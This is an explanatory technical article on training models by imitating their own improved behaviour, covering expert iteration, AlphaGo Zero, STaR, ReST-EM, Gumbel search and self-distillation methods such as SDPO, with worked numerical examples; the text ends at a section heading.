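# Training a policy on its own improved behaviour: how the loop works and where it stalls or drifts

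## What is a loop in which a learner imitates its own improved behaviour?

Some machine learning systems improve by imitating their own best behaviour. The system first produces better behaviour than usual with help, such as a long search, a filter that discards failures, or a hint. It then trains to produce the same behaviour without the help. This makes the system slightly better, so the same help can now produce slightly better behaviour, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned this way from only the rules of the game. Many methods for teaching language models to solve mathematics problems use the same loop.

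A few terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. In a board game, the state is the position and the action is a move. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so an answer is a chain of hundreds or thousands of actions. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A *demonstration* is a record of the states someone or something passed through and the action it took in each.

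*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions, without using a reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the demonstrator can be any policy, not necessarily a good one. Imitation copies bad actions as faithfully as good ones, so the behaviour has to be improved before the learner imitates it.

Each *round* of the loop can be split into two steps. The *improvement step* turns the current policy into a better target, and the *imitation step* trains the policy to match that target. The improved version is the *teacher*, the current policy is the *student*, and the teacher's output is an *improved demonstration*. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) showed that standard reinforcement learning updates can be split into the same two steps, even though they look like plain hill-climbing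 on reward.

### One round, worked through

Suppose a language model writes ten attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, and two of them reach it. A script compares each final answer with the known one and discards the eight failures. The two correct attempts become training data, as if a tutor had written them, and training makes the model more likely to write text like them. If the retrained model then solves the problem in four attempts out of ten, the next round has four demonstrations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran essentially this loop in *STaR*, over thousands of problems at a time.

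With unlimited samples, the target in this round would be the model's own behaviour restricted to its successes. If the model finds the answer by factoring 15% of the time and by substitution 5% of the time, and fails the other 80%, the target uses factoring 75% of the time and substitution 25%. The filter only moves probability from failures to methods the model already had.

The model wrote every token of the ten attempts, so the only new information it got was ten verdicts of pass or fail, which is at most ten bits. The verdicts came from an *outside verifier*, a check of correctness that does not depend on the learner. Here the check uses a known answer. For a program it could be unit tests, and for a theorem, a proof checker.

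Other loops get their advantage from a simulator or a hint. With a simulator, the learner can test actions the policy would not normally take. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) describes the usual method, which is to try each action in turn from one state, let the current policy play on from there, and average the rewards over many such runs. Zelikman and colleagues used a hint. For problems the model had failed, they put the correct answer into the prompt, collected the reasoning the model then wrote, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. Text that only the teacher gets, such as this hint, is called *privileged information*.

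Extra computation is unusual because it adds no facts. The rules of a board game already determine the best move in every position, and a search works out more of what those rules imply than a network can in one pass. Training stores the result in the network, and the next search starts from the updated network. Finally, a model can grade its own attempts with no outside check. Any gain must then come from the model being better at recognising good answers than at writing them.

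The term "self-improvement" can refer to more than one of these. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as iterative improvement without ongoing human annotation or correction, and allows verifiers, reward models and even separate teacher models inside the loop.

### What the imitation loss measures

The imitation step uses a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. If q(a) is the teacher's probability of action a in some state and p(a) is the student's, the usual choice is *cross-entropy*, −Σ q(a) log p(a), which is large when the student gives low probability to actions the teacher often takes. If the teacher supplies only a sampled action rather than probabilities, the loss is −log p of that action, and its average over many samples approaches the cross-entropy.

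Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write out the identity that connects this loss to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

cross-entropy = entropy of q + KL(q, p), where KL(q, p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / p(a)].

The entropy of q measures the teacher's randomness, which the student cannot change. Lowering cross-entropy therefore means lowering KL(q, p), known as *forward KL*. Swapping the two policies gives *reverse KL*, KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], which generally has a different value because KL is not symmetric.

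Two actions are enough to see it. The teacher picks A or B with equal probability, and the student picks A 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, cross-entropy is −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.204. The teacher's entropy is 0.693, which leaves a forward KL of 0.511. Reverse KL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. More lopsided cases pull the two apart:

| Teacher (A, B) | Student (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
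|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | infinite | 0.693 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | infinite |

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it grows without limit as the student's probability of doing something the teacher does approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it rises only a little when the student drops one of the teacher's behaviours, but becomes infinite if the student does something the teacher never does. A student that can copy the teacher perfectly brings both to zero, so the choice between them matters mostly when the student can't. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose distribution has two separate peaks and a student limited to a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both peaks and puts a good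 deal of probability in the gap between them, where the teacher has little. Minimising reverse KL fits the curve to just one of the peaks.

Forward KL suits the filtered loop. In the example above, the target gives each successful attempt five times its old probability, so the forward KL from target to current policy is ln 5, or 1.609. In general, it is minus the natural logarithm of the success rate, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts starts much further from its target (6.9) than one that succeeds once in five. Reverse KL would be infinite, because the current policy fails 80% of the time and the target gives those failures zero probability.

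### Whose states the learner trains on

A loss compares two policies in a given set of states. Training is *on-policy* when those states come from sequences the current student produced, and *off-policy* when they come from another source, such as the teacher, a fixed set of textbook solutions, or an earlier version of the student. Song and Zheng point out that on-policy data goes stale as training changes the student.

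The choice matters because the student's own actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step in the states its teacher visits, and a run lasts 100 steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a state the training data never covered, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then results in 100 mistakes, one at step 2 results in 99, and so on, so the expected total is about 0.001 × 5,050, or five mistakes.

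In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound as T²ε for T steps and error rate ε, and note that growth is in fact quadratic on some problems. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case rate for language models that learn from a teacher's text, with answer length in place of T.

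DAgger lets the student act, then asks the teacher what it would have done in the states the student reached. These labelled states are added to the dataset, the student retrains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. The bound on the student's extra loss relative to the teacher is then roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the student's error rate per step, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When the teacher can recover quickly, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. When a single error is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation of the teacher.

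Foster and colleagues showed that much of the long-accepted gap between copying recorded demonstrations and DAgger-style training came from the way earlier analyses measured error. If the student trains with the logarithmic loss above, uses one set of parameters for all time steps, and can represent a deterministic teacher exactly, its shortfall in reward grows only linearly with the number of time steps, even when it learns from recorded demonstrations. If the teacher acts at random, the growth can be quadratic again unless a condition much like quick recovery holds. A self-imitation loop may not meet the requirement that the student can represent the teacher, because a network that answers in one pass may be unable to reproduce the moves it makes when it simulates thousands of games before each one.

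On-policy training depends on the teacher being useful in the states the student reaches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a small language model on its own attempts at mathematics problems it had failed at least a quarter of the time, using a larger, frozen teacher. The student's divergence from the teacher fell steadily, but its accuracy on a competition test dropped in all eight configurations they counted. They suspect that when the teacher has to continue a solution that already contains an error, it predicts a plausible continuation of the error. The same code raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems, so a bug is unlikely to explain the drop.

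The size of the drop is very uncertain, because the main test has 30 problems and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. But the observation that a student can move closer to its teacher and get worse at the task does not depend on the exact figure.

### Where the loop came from

The oldest version of this loop is policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. It computes the exact long-run value of every action under the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats until nothing changes. The policy improvement theorem, as stated in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), guarantees that the new policy is at least as good in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. There is no imitation step because a table stores the improved policy exactly.

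Tables are impractical when a problem has too many states to list. Around 2003 two groups of researchers replaced the table with a classifier trained on the actions that did best in simulated runs. This added imitation to the loop but weakened the guarantee. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis write that approximate versions may never converge, though in practice they reach good policies within a few iterations.

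Anthony, Tian and Barber named the scheme expert iteration in their 2017 paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They used it to train a neural network, the student, to play the board game Hex, with a tree search as the teacher. AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, used the same design. Zelikman and colleagues say expert iteration helped inspire their language-model loop, which replaces the search with a check of the final answer. More recent methods often use *self-distillation*, where the teacher is the same language model with a worked solution or an error message added to its input, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that addition.

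The loop differs from ordinary *distillation*, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a large one that already has the skill. In the loop, the teacher is the student plus some help, so the teacher improves when the student does, and any new skill has to come from the verifier, the simulator, the hint or the search. Anthony and colleagues point out that one version of expert iteration becomes DAgger if the teacher is kept fixed.

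An improving teacher doesn't guarantee steady progress, because the loop can stall or drift. It *stalls* when further rounds bring no gain. This can happen because the model gets no demonstrations from problems it fails in all ten attempts, and the filter has nothing to remove when all ten succeed. Zelikman and colleagues found that without hints, their loop eventually stopped solving new problems. The loop *drifts* when further rounds change behaviour in a direction nobody chose. The script in the worked example checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through bad algebra passes, and the next model learns the bad algebra too.

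## How do search and selection produce better demonstrations?

A learner can outdo its usual behaviour through search, which means working longer on each decision, or through selection, which means acting as usual many times and keeping the attempts that turned out well. The best-known results for search come from board games, where a program can simulate any move with very little computation and the rules determine who won.

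### Expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move, the tree stores the number of simulations that have tried it, N(a), and their average result, Q(a). In the version that AlphaGo Zero made standard, each simulation walks down the tree by taking the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

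where P(a) is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the search adds that position, estimates who is winning there, and updates the counts and averages along the path.

The policy guides the search through the second term. With c = 1 and 100 simulations so far, a move with probability 0.3 has a bonus of 3 if it has had no simulations, 0.5 if it has had five, and 0.06 if it has had 49. The search therefore tries the moves the policy rates highly early on, but it keeps simulating a move only if the results are good.

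When the budget runs out, the share of simulations that went to each move becomes the training target. One round looks like this:

1. The current network plays games against itself to collect positions.
2. From each position, a search guided by the network runs a fixed number of simulations.
3. A network trains to predict the visit shares, with cross-entropy as the loss.
4. The new network replaces the old one inside the search.

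Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The search finds that the second move wins more often than the network expected and ends with visit shares of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The cross-entropy is −0.2 ln 0.5 − 0.7 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.2 = 1.14. The visit shares have an entropy of 0.80, so training has a forward KL of 0.34 to remove.

The gradient with respect to the *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, is the network's probabilities minus the visit shares, or (0.3, −0.4, 0.1). A step of size 1 against that gradient moves the policy to about (0.37, 0.45, 0.18) and cuts the KL to 0.13. The network now gives the second move the highest probability before any search.

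### What happened in Hex and Go

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board and first tested the imitation step alone. They trained one network to predict only the move that a 10,000-simulation search chose, and another to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so the loss penalises confusing those moves less than it penalises choosing a much worse one.

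After further training on positions it had reached itself, the student network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was copying. Putting the network inside the search then produced a player that beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made each simulation about twice as slow, but doubling the plain search's budget instead would have given a win rate of only 56%.

Repeating the cycle kept improving the player, and later students comfortably beat earlier teachers, which would be impossible if training only compressed a fixed expert. The final player won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a tournament-winning program with hand-built Hex knowledge, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many simulations. A newer and stronger MoHex was not available for the match, so Anthony and colleagues called their player competitive with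 the state of the art but could not say whether it was better.

AlphaGo Zero ran the same loop with about 100,000 times more training computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and a prediction v of the winner. Its loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

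where π is the search's distribution over moves and z is the actual result, +1 or −1. The middle term is the imitation loss from the worked position. The first term trains the network's judgement of positions, which the next search uses in place of playing games out to the end. AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard that the Hex program lacked: a new network took over only if it beat the current one.

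Its first run took three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. A larger network then trained for 40 days, and Silver and colleagues rated it both with and without search:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

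A network that looks no moves ahead therefore played almost as well as a 2015 program that searched on 176 graphics processors. But even after 29 million games of learning to imitate the search, it was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with search. The Elo formula converts that gap to about one win in 200,000 games for the raw network, though the formula is unreliable for gaps this large.

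The gap could mean that the network needed more training, or that one pass through a network can't reproduce what a search works out. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared raw Hex networks with the same networks plus an 800-simulation tree search. The search added 481 Elo points after 10 epochs of training, 244 after 230, and 171 after 450. Each number comes from a separate tournament with its own scale, so only the trend is informative. It suggests that the gap narrows as the network learns to reproduce the search's results, and that the search has less to add in each round. The same experiments also showed that small differences in search strength build up, because a slightly weaker search produces a weaker network, which then guides the next search.

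### When a small search makes the policy worse

A search that tries only a few moves can choose worse moves than the policy it started from. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example that uses the same prior as above, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the moves' true values are (0, 0, 1). A player that samples from the policy picks the third move 20% of the time, so its expected value is 0.2. A search with two simulations that checks the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0 and picks one of them, so the expected value falls to 0. Training the network on that choice teaches it to stop playing the only good move.

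AlphaZero, the 2018 successor that also plays chess and shogi, adds random noise to the prior so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. This helps exploration but does not guarantee a better policy, since noise can make an already optimal policy worse. The problem is serious when moves far outnumber simulations, and a full-size Go board has 362 possible actions.

Danihelka and colleagues repair the search with a classical sampling trick. Draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each move and add it to that move's logit. The move with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the policy. Taking the top n totals gives n different moves, sampled without replacement. The search evaluates those n moves and picks the one with the highest

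g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)),

where q(a) is the value the search found and σ is any increasing function.

The n candidates always include the move with the highest g + logit, which is the one the plain policy would have played. If another candidate scores higher once the search adds σ(q), its value must be at least as high as that move's. So for any draw of the random numbers, the search does at least as well as the plain policy would have done with the same draw.

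In the example, the third move is one of the two sampled candidates with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.486. If σ weights values heavily enough, the search picks the third move whenever it is sampled, and the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.486.

The training target also needs fixing, because visit shares give zero probability to every move the search skipped. Danihelka and colleagues fill in the missing values with the policy's average value, then add σ of the completed values to the logits. Suppose the search has visited only the first two moves and found a value of 0 for both. The third move gets the average, 0.2. With σ(q) = 5q, the new target is about (0.37, 0.22, 0.40). The unvisited move's probability doubles because the other two did worse than average.

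They tested the method in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on full-size Go, the two were about equally strong, so the fix matters most when simulations are limited.

The guarantee assumes that the search measures values correctly. In practice, a learned network estimates them, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that a policy can improve under the estimated values without improving under the true ones. If the network had wrongly rated the first move at 1, the same procedure would have pushed the policy towards a worthless move.

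Search has since moved beyond board games. For robots that rearrange objects, *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) trains the policy on every action in the tree that led to a feasible new arrangement. A separate value function learns how often each branch ended in success. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses a best-of-100 search on 1,000 new problems per round. The simulation clock stops while the search plans, so planning can be slow without penalty, which would not be true on a real robot.

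### Imitating the best past attempts

In selection, the learner acts, looks at the total reward, and imitates its own best runs. This doesn't require a simulator that can rewind to an earlier state. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (Gangwani, Liu and Peng, 2018) keeps the ten highest-scoring runs so far in a memory. A classifier learns to distinguish state-action pairs in that memory from those of the current policy, and the policy earns extra reward for actions that resemble those in the memory. A related method by Oh and colleagues (2018) reuses a past action whenever its result was better than the learner's current estimate for that state.

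Self-imitation helps most when reward is rare. On a simulated walking task with a humanoid body, where the total reward arrived only at the end of a run, self-imitation scored 3,602 points against 532 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When reward arrived at every step, PPO did better, with 4,149 against 3,339. This is probably because a good complete run provides a step-by-step signal that the final score lacks, which adds little when the environment already provides one.

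Gangwani and colleagues point out that the memory is useless until the learner has stumbled on some reward. They also note that if a small reward lies nearby and a large one far away, the memory fills with runs to the small one, and imitating those runs makes the learner less likely to explore further. In a maze built to test this, eight independent self-imitating learners got stuck on the small reward. When the eight were trained to behave differently from one another, several reached the larger one.

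The third problem is that filtering only by results can't separate good choices from lucky ones. Suppose one slot machine pays out 50% of the time and another 60%, and the learner tries both equally often. The worse machine produces 45% of the wins, so imitating winning plays moves the policy from 50–50 to 45–55, while the best policy always plays the second machine. Repeating the process with fresh plays would multiply the odds of choosing the better machine by 1.2 each round, but a memory of past wins contains plays from both.

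### STaR and ReST-EM

For language models, the usual filter is whether the final answer is correct. Zelikman and colleagues started STaR from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a prompt with a few worked examples. In each round the model attempts every problem once, then retries those it got wrong, this time with the answer as a hint. A hinted attempt counts only if it also ends in the right answer. All the successful reasoning then becomes training data for a fresh copy of the original model, since restarting each time limits overfitting.

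| Test | Prompting only | Trained to answer directly | STaR, no hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The 72.5% nearly matched the 73.0% that GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored after training to answer directly. Hints mattered much more on some tasks than on others. When the model was learning to add whole numbers, one round with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. Hints also let it learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without them it had to master each length before it made progress on the next. On GSM8K, hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems, so they could hardly have made much difference.

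Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and sampled more attempts. Their method, ReST-EM, takes its name from *expectation-maximisation*, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a problem, and let q be any other distribution over answers. Then

log (success rate of p) ≥ E_q[log (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong)] − KL(q, p).

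The expectation is zero if q contains only right answers and minus infinity otherwise. The expectation step picks the q that maximises the right-hand side. This q is the model's own distribution restricted to right answers. The maximisation step holds q fixed and trains p to reduce KL(q, p), the same forward KL as before. The loop of sampling, filtering and imitating is therefore expectation-maximisation with a pass-or-fail reward.

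The inequality also gives a minimum success rate for any given KL. A model that succeeds 20% of the time starts at a KL of 1.609, as in the ten-attempt example. If training lowers the KL to 0.916, the success rate must be at least e^(−0.916), or 40%. This holds for a single problem and the exact q. When q is estimated from a few dozen samples and thousands of problems share one network, the bound is only a guide.

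Singh and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, which consists of competition problems, and APPS, which consists of programming tasks with unit tests. They drew 32 attempts per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem, kept at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and retrained the base model each round. The small model's accuracy rose by 5.94 points on MATH and 5.6 on APPS, and the large model's rose by 6.34 on MATH and 6.4 on APPS.

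When trained on one solution per problem for the same set of about 5,000 problems, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because its own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. On MATH, three ordinary rounds reached 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. Iteration therefore added 1.6 points beyond extra sampling, a small part of the total gain. On APPS, the second round made the model worse.

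The two projects had conflicting results on hints. Zelikman and colleagues found that hints helped, while sampling more varied attempts produced right answers with bad reasoning and made the model worse. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that hints substantially increased the number of right answers with bad reasoning, and they built their method on varied sampling.

The strength of the starting model may explain the sampling half of this. If 2% of attempts reach the right answer by luck and another 3% reach it through sound reasoning, 40% of the selected demonstrations are bad. If sound reasoning succeeds in 40% of attempts instead, the bad share falls below 5%. GPT-J solved only about 3% of GSM8K at the start, so there was little sound reasoning for its filter to keep. Neither project ran the comparison needed to test this explanation.

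### Can search results from games teach a language model?

Tree search is harder to apply to text, where each step offers tens of thousands of tokens and there are no rules for scoring a half-finished argument. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training separate networks to play four small board games, including Connect Four, with 50 simulations per move. A program then turned each search into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and follows what happens next. They trained language models on this text, mostly by self-distillation in which the teacher is given the text as a hint.

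The headline result is that a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 24.1% to 36.6% on the average of six mathematics tests after training only on games. The control experiment changes how that should be read. In the control, the examples came from a simple rule-following bot that did no search at all:

| Model | Mathematics before | After rule-bot examples | After search examples |
|---|---|---|---|
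| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The rule bot accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained on the first model, and search adds almost nothing on the others. Much of the gain probably comes from practice at reasoning step by step and answering in the required format, which a base model often lacks. Search helped more on unfamiliar games, where the 4B model's win rate rose from 15% to 35% with the rule bot and to 45% with search.

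Copying the search text directly did much worse than self-distillation, which trains on the student's own answers. For the 8B model with thinking on, copying cut the share of legal moves on unfamiliar games from 100% to 30.6%, while self-distillation kept it at 100%.

This is also not strictly a self-improvement loop, because the game networks never learn from the language model. Molfetta and colleagues chose this design to keep the language model's errors out of its own training data. The drawback is that the game networks do not improve when the language model does.

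### Consulting copies of itself

Search and filtering both need a way to score results. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a loop for tasks where no such score exists and the correct answer may be too hard for a person to recognise. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so the person doesn't have to take part in every question.

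One test problem was to apply the same shuffle to a list many times and report where an item ends up. The question "Where does item 5 go after 16 shuffles?" splits into "Where does it go after 8?" and "Where does the item in that position go after another 8?" A model that can handle 8 shuffles can therefore produce demonstrations for 16, and after training on those it can produce demonstrations for 32. The improvement comes from combining answers, so in principle the loop can learn to answer questions that the original model would never have got right by luck.

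Errors also combine. If the answers for 8 shuffles are right 95% of the time, those for 16 are right about 90% of the time. A learner that copied every error would drop to 81% at 32 shuffles and 66% at 64. In the experiments, learners still mastered all five algorithmic tasks, and at worst they learned modestly more slowly than when trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can break down messy questions about policy or science in the same way.

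### What each route costs and needs

| Route | Work behind a demonstration | Needed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero, 10,000 in Hex | Exact rules or a simulator, and the result of the game |
| Best past runs | Ordinary practice plus a small memory | A total score for each run |
| STaR | One attempt, and a second with a hint after a failure | Known answers |
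| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 attempts per problem | Known answers or unit tests |
| Search distillation from games | 50 simulations per move, after training a separate game network | Game rules |
| Iterated amplification | Several model calls per question | A reliable way to split questions and combine answers |

Filtering is simple and takes little compute as long as the model already succeeds fairly often. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, 32 attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one demonstration. At a 1% success rate this falls to 28%, and at 0.1% to 3%. Tree search works better when successes are rare because it can improve one move at a time, and it produces a target for every position rather than a single result for the whole attempt. This advantage depends on being able to return to a position and try another move, and on having a reasonably accurate estimate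 of who is ahead before the game ends.

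## How can a model teach itself with extra information?

Extra text in the input can improve a language model's answers without any search. A model can often fix a faulty program it has written after reading the error message, or follow a worked solution to a problem it can't solve alone. But the improvement lasts only while the text is in the input. Self-distillation is meant to make the improvement permanent by training a student, which sees only the question, to answer as if it had also seen the teacher's extra text.

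### Context distillation

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, studied an early form called *context distillation*. The model reads a question along with detailed instructions and writes an answer. It then trains to produce that answer from the question alone. With x for the question, c for the extra text and y for the answer, the loss is

off-policy loss = average of −log student(y | x), over answers y sampled from teacher(y | x, c).

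This is the familiar cross-entropy, applied to whole answers that the teacher wrote. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.

In one experiment, the extra text described the task. An 11-billion-parameter model was tested on ten language tasks and scored from 0 to 100 by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. Without the description, it scored 9.0 because nothing in its input identified the task. After context distillation, it scored 34.7, compared with the teacher's 43.4, and its inputs and outputs were 11 times shorter than the teacher's.

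In another experiment, the extra text was the model's own working. A small model first learned from 500 examples to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out each step, and got 93% of the answers right. It then trained on its final answers with the steps removed, and its accuracy at adding without writing out the steps rose from 0% to 95%. So extra text can supply computation as well as facts, much as tree search does for a Go network.

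Snell and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same four examples of database queries. Training on the examples directly gave 13.4% accuracy on new queries, while putting them in the teacher's input and distilling the result gave 22.1%.

### Letting the student write

Context distillation is off-policy, because the teacher writes the answers. Three papers from January 2026 use an on-policy version. The student writes the answer, and the teacher only computes how likely each token would have been with the hint in view:

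on-policy loss = average of Σ D[student(· | x, y so far), teacher(· | x, c, y so far)], over answers y sampled from the student.

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and D is a divergence such as reverse KL. The teacher only processes the finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating text one token at a time.

The teacher and student share weights, so training could lower the loss by moving the teacher's predictions towards the student's instead of the reverse. That would train the model to ignore the hint. Implementations prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, which treats the teacher's probabilities as constants when computing the update.

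### SDPO, step by step

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed their method, SDPO, for tasks that return text as well as a score. One update works like this:

1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message with a line number.
3. The model re-scores every token of each answer with the feedback added to the question. If another attempt in the batch succeeded, that attempt goes into the hint too.
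4. A gradient step moves the student's predictions towards these new probabilities.

In one example, the task was to write a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote a range that included n. The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model was given this feedback, but no corrected code, its probabilities changed sharply at only a few tokens, around the end of the range.

Reinforcement learning methods multiply each update by an *advantage*, a number that is positive for actions to encourage and negative for actions to discourage. GRPO, a common method for language models, uses the answer's reward minus the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. If two answers out of ten are right, every token in those two gets +0.8 and every token in the other eight gets −0.2, including the correct lines of a program that failed because of one bad line. SDPO gives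 each possible token its own advantage:

advantage = log [teacher's probability / student's probability].

Suppose three tokens are possible at some point in the answer:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.41 |

The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.57, which is exactly minus the reverse KL. Raising the average advantage is therefore the same as lowering the divergence. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits moves the student to about (0.41, 0.14, 0.45) and cuts the reverse KL to 0.27. Token B has the largest advantage, but its probability rises by only 0.04 because the reverse KL gradient for each token scales with the student's own probability for it. The student therefore needs many steps to learn a correction it would rarely have written.

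Unlike GRPO's advantage, this advantage measures agreement with the hinted model and may not track reward. If the hint lowers the probability the model gives a correct line, training will make the model less likely to write that line.

### How SDPO compares with GRPO

The first comparison used science questions and tool use, where the environment reports only whether an attempt was right or wrong. A successful attempt from the same batch served as the hint for a failed one. SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models and five subjects, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

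Results varied widely around that average. After five hours of training, GRPO was ahead in three of the ten pairings of model and subject. In one pairing, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model on chemistry, SDPO led by 23 points. Excluding that pairing, SDPO's average lead shrinks to about one point. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average, with fewer circular passages.

The result was clearer in programming. Hübotter and colleagues used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6 and an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The model scored 27.9% at the start, 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used half of each problem's tests and validation used all of them, apparently on the same problems, so these scores may be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar problems.

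Both the feedback text and the separate advantage for each token contribute to SDPO's lead over GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by averaging SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still used the feedback and beat GRPO, but it did worse than full SDPO.

The off-policy alternative is to train the model on successful answers written by its hinted version. This reached only 42.7% and lowered scores on unrelated tests slightly more than SDPO did.

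SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, from slight at 0.6 billion parameters to large at 8 billion. With an older and weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This makes sense if SDPO depends on how well the model can work out from feedback where it went wrong. Adding GRPO's advantage estimate to SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the larger ones.

### Learning before the first success

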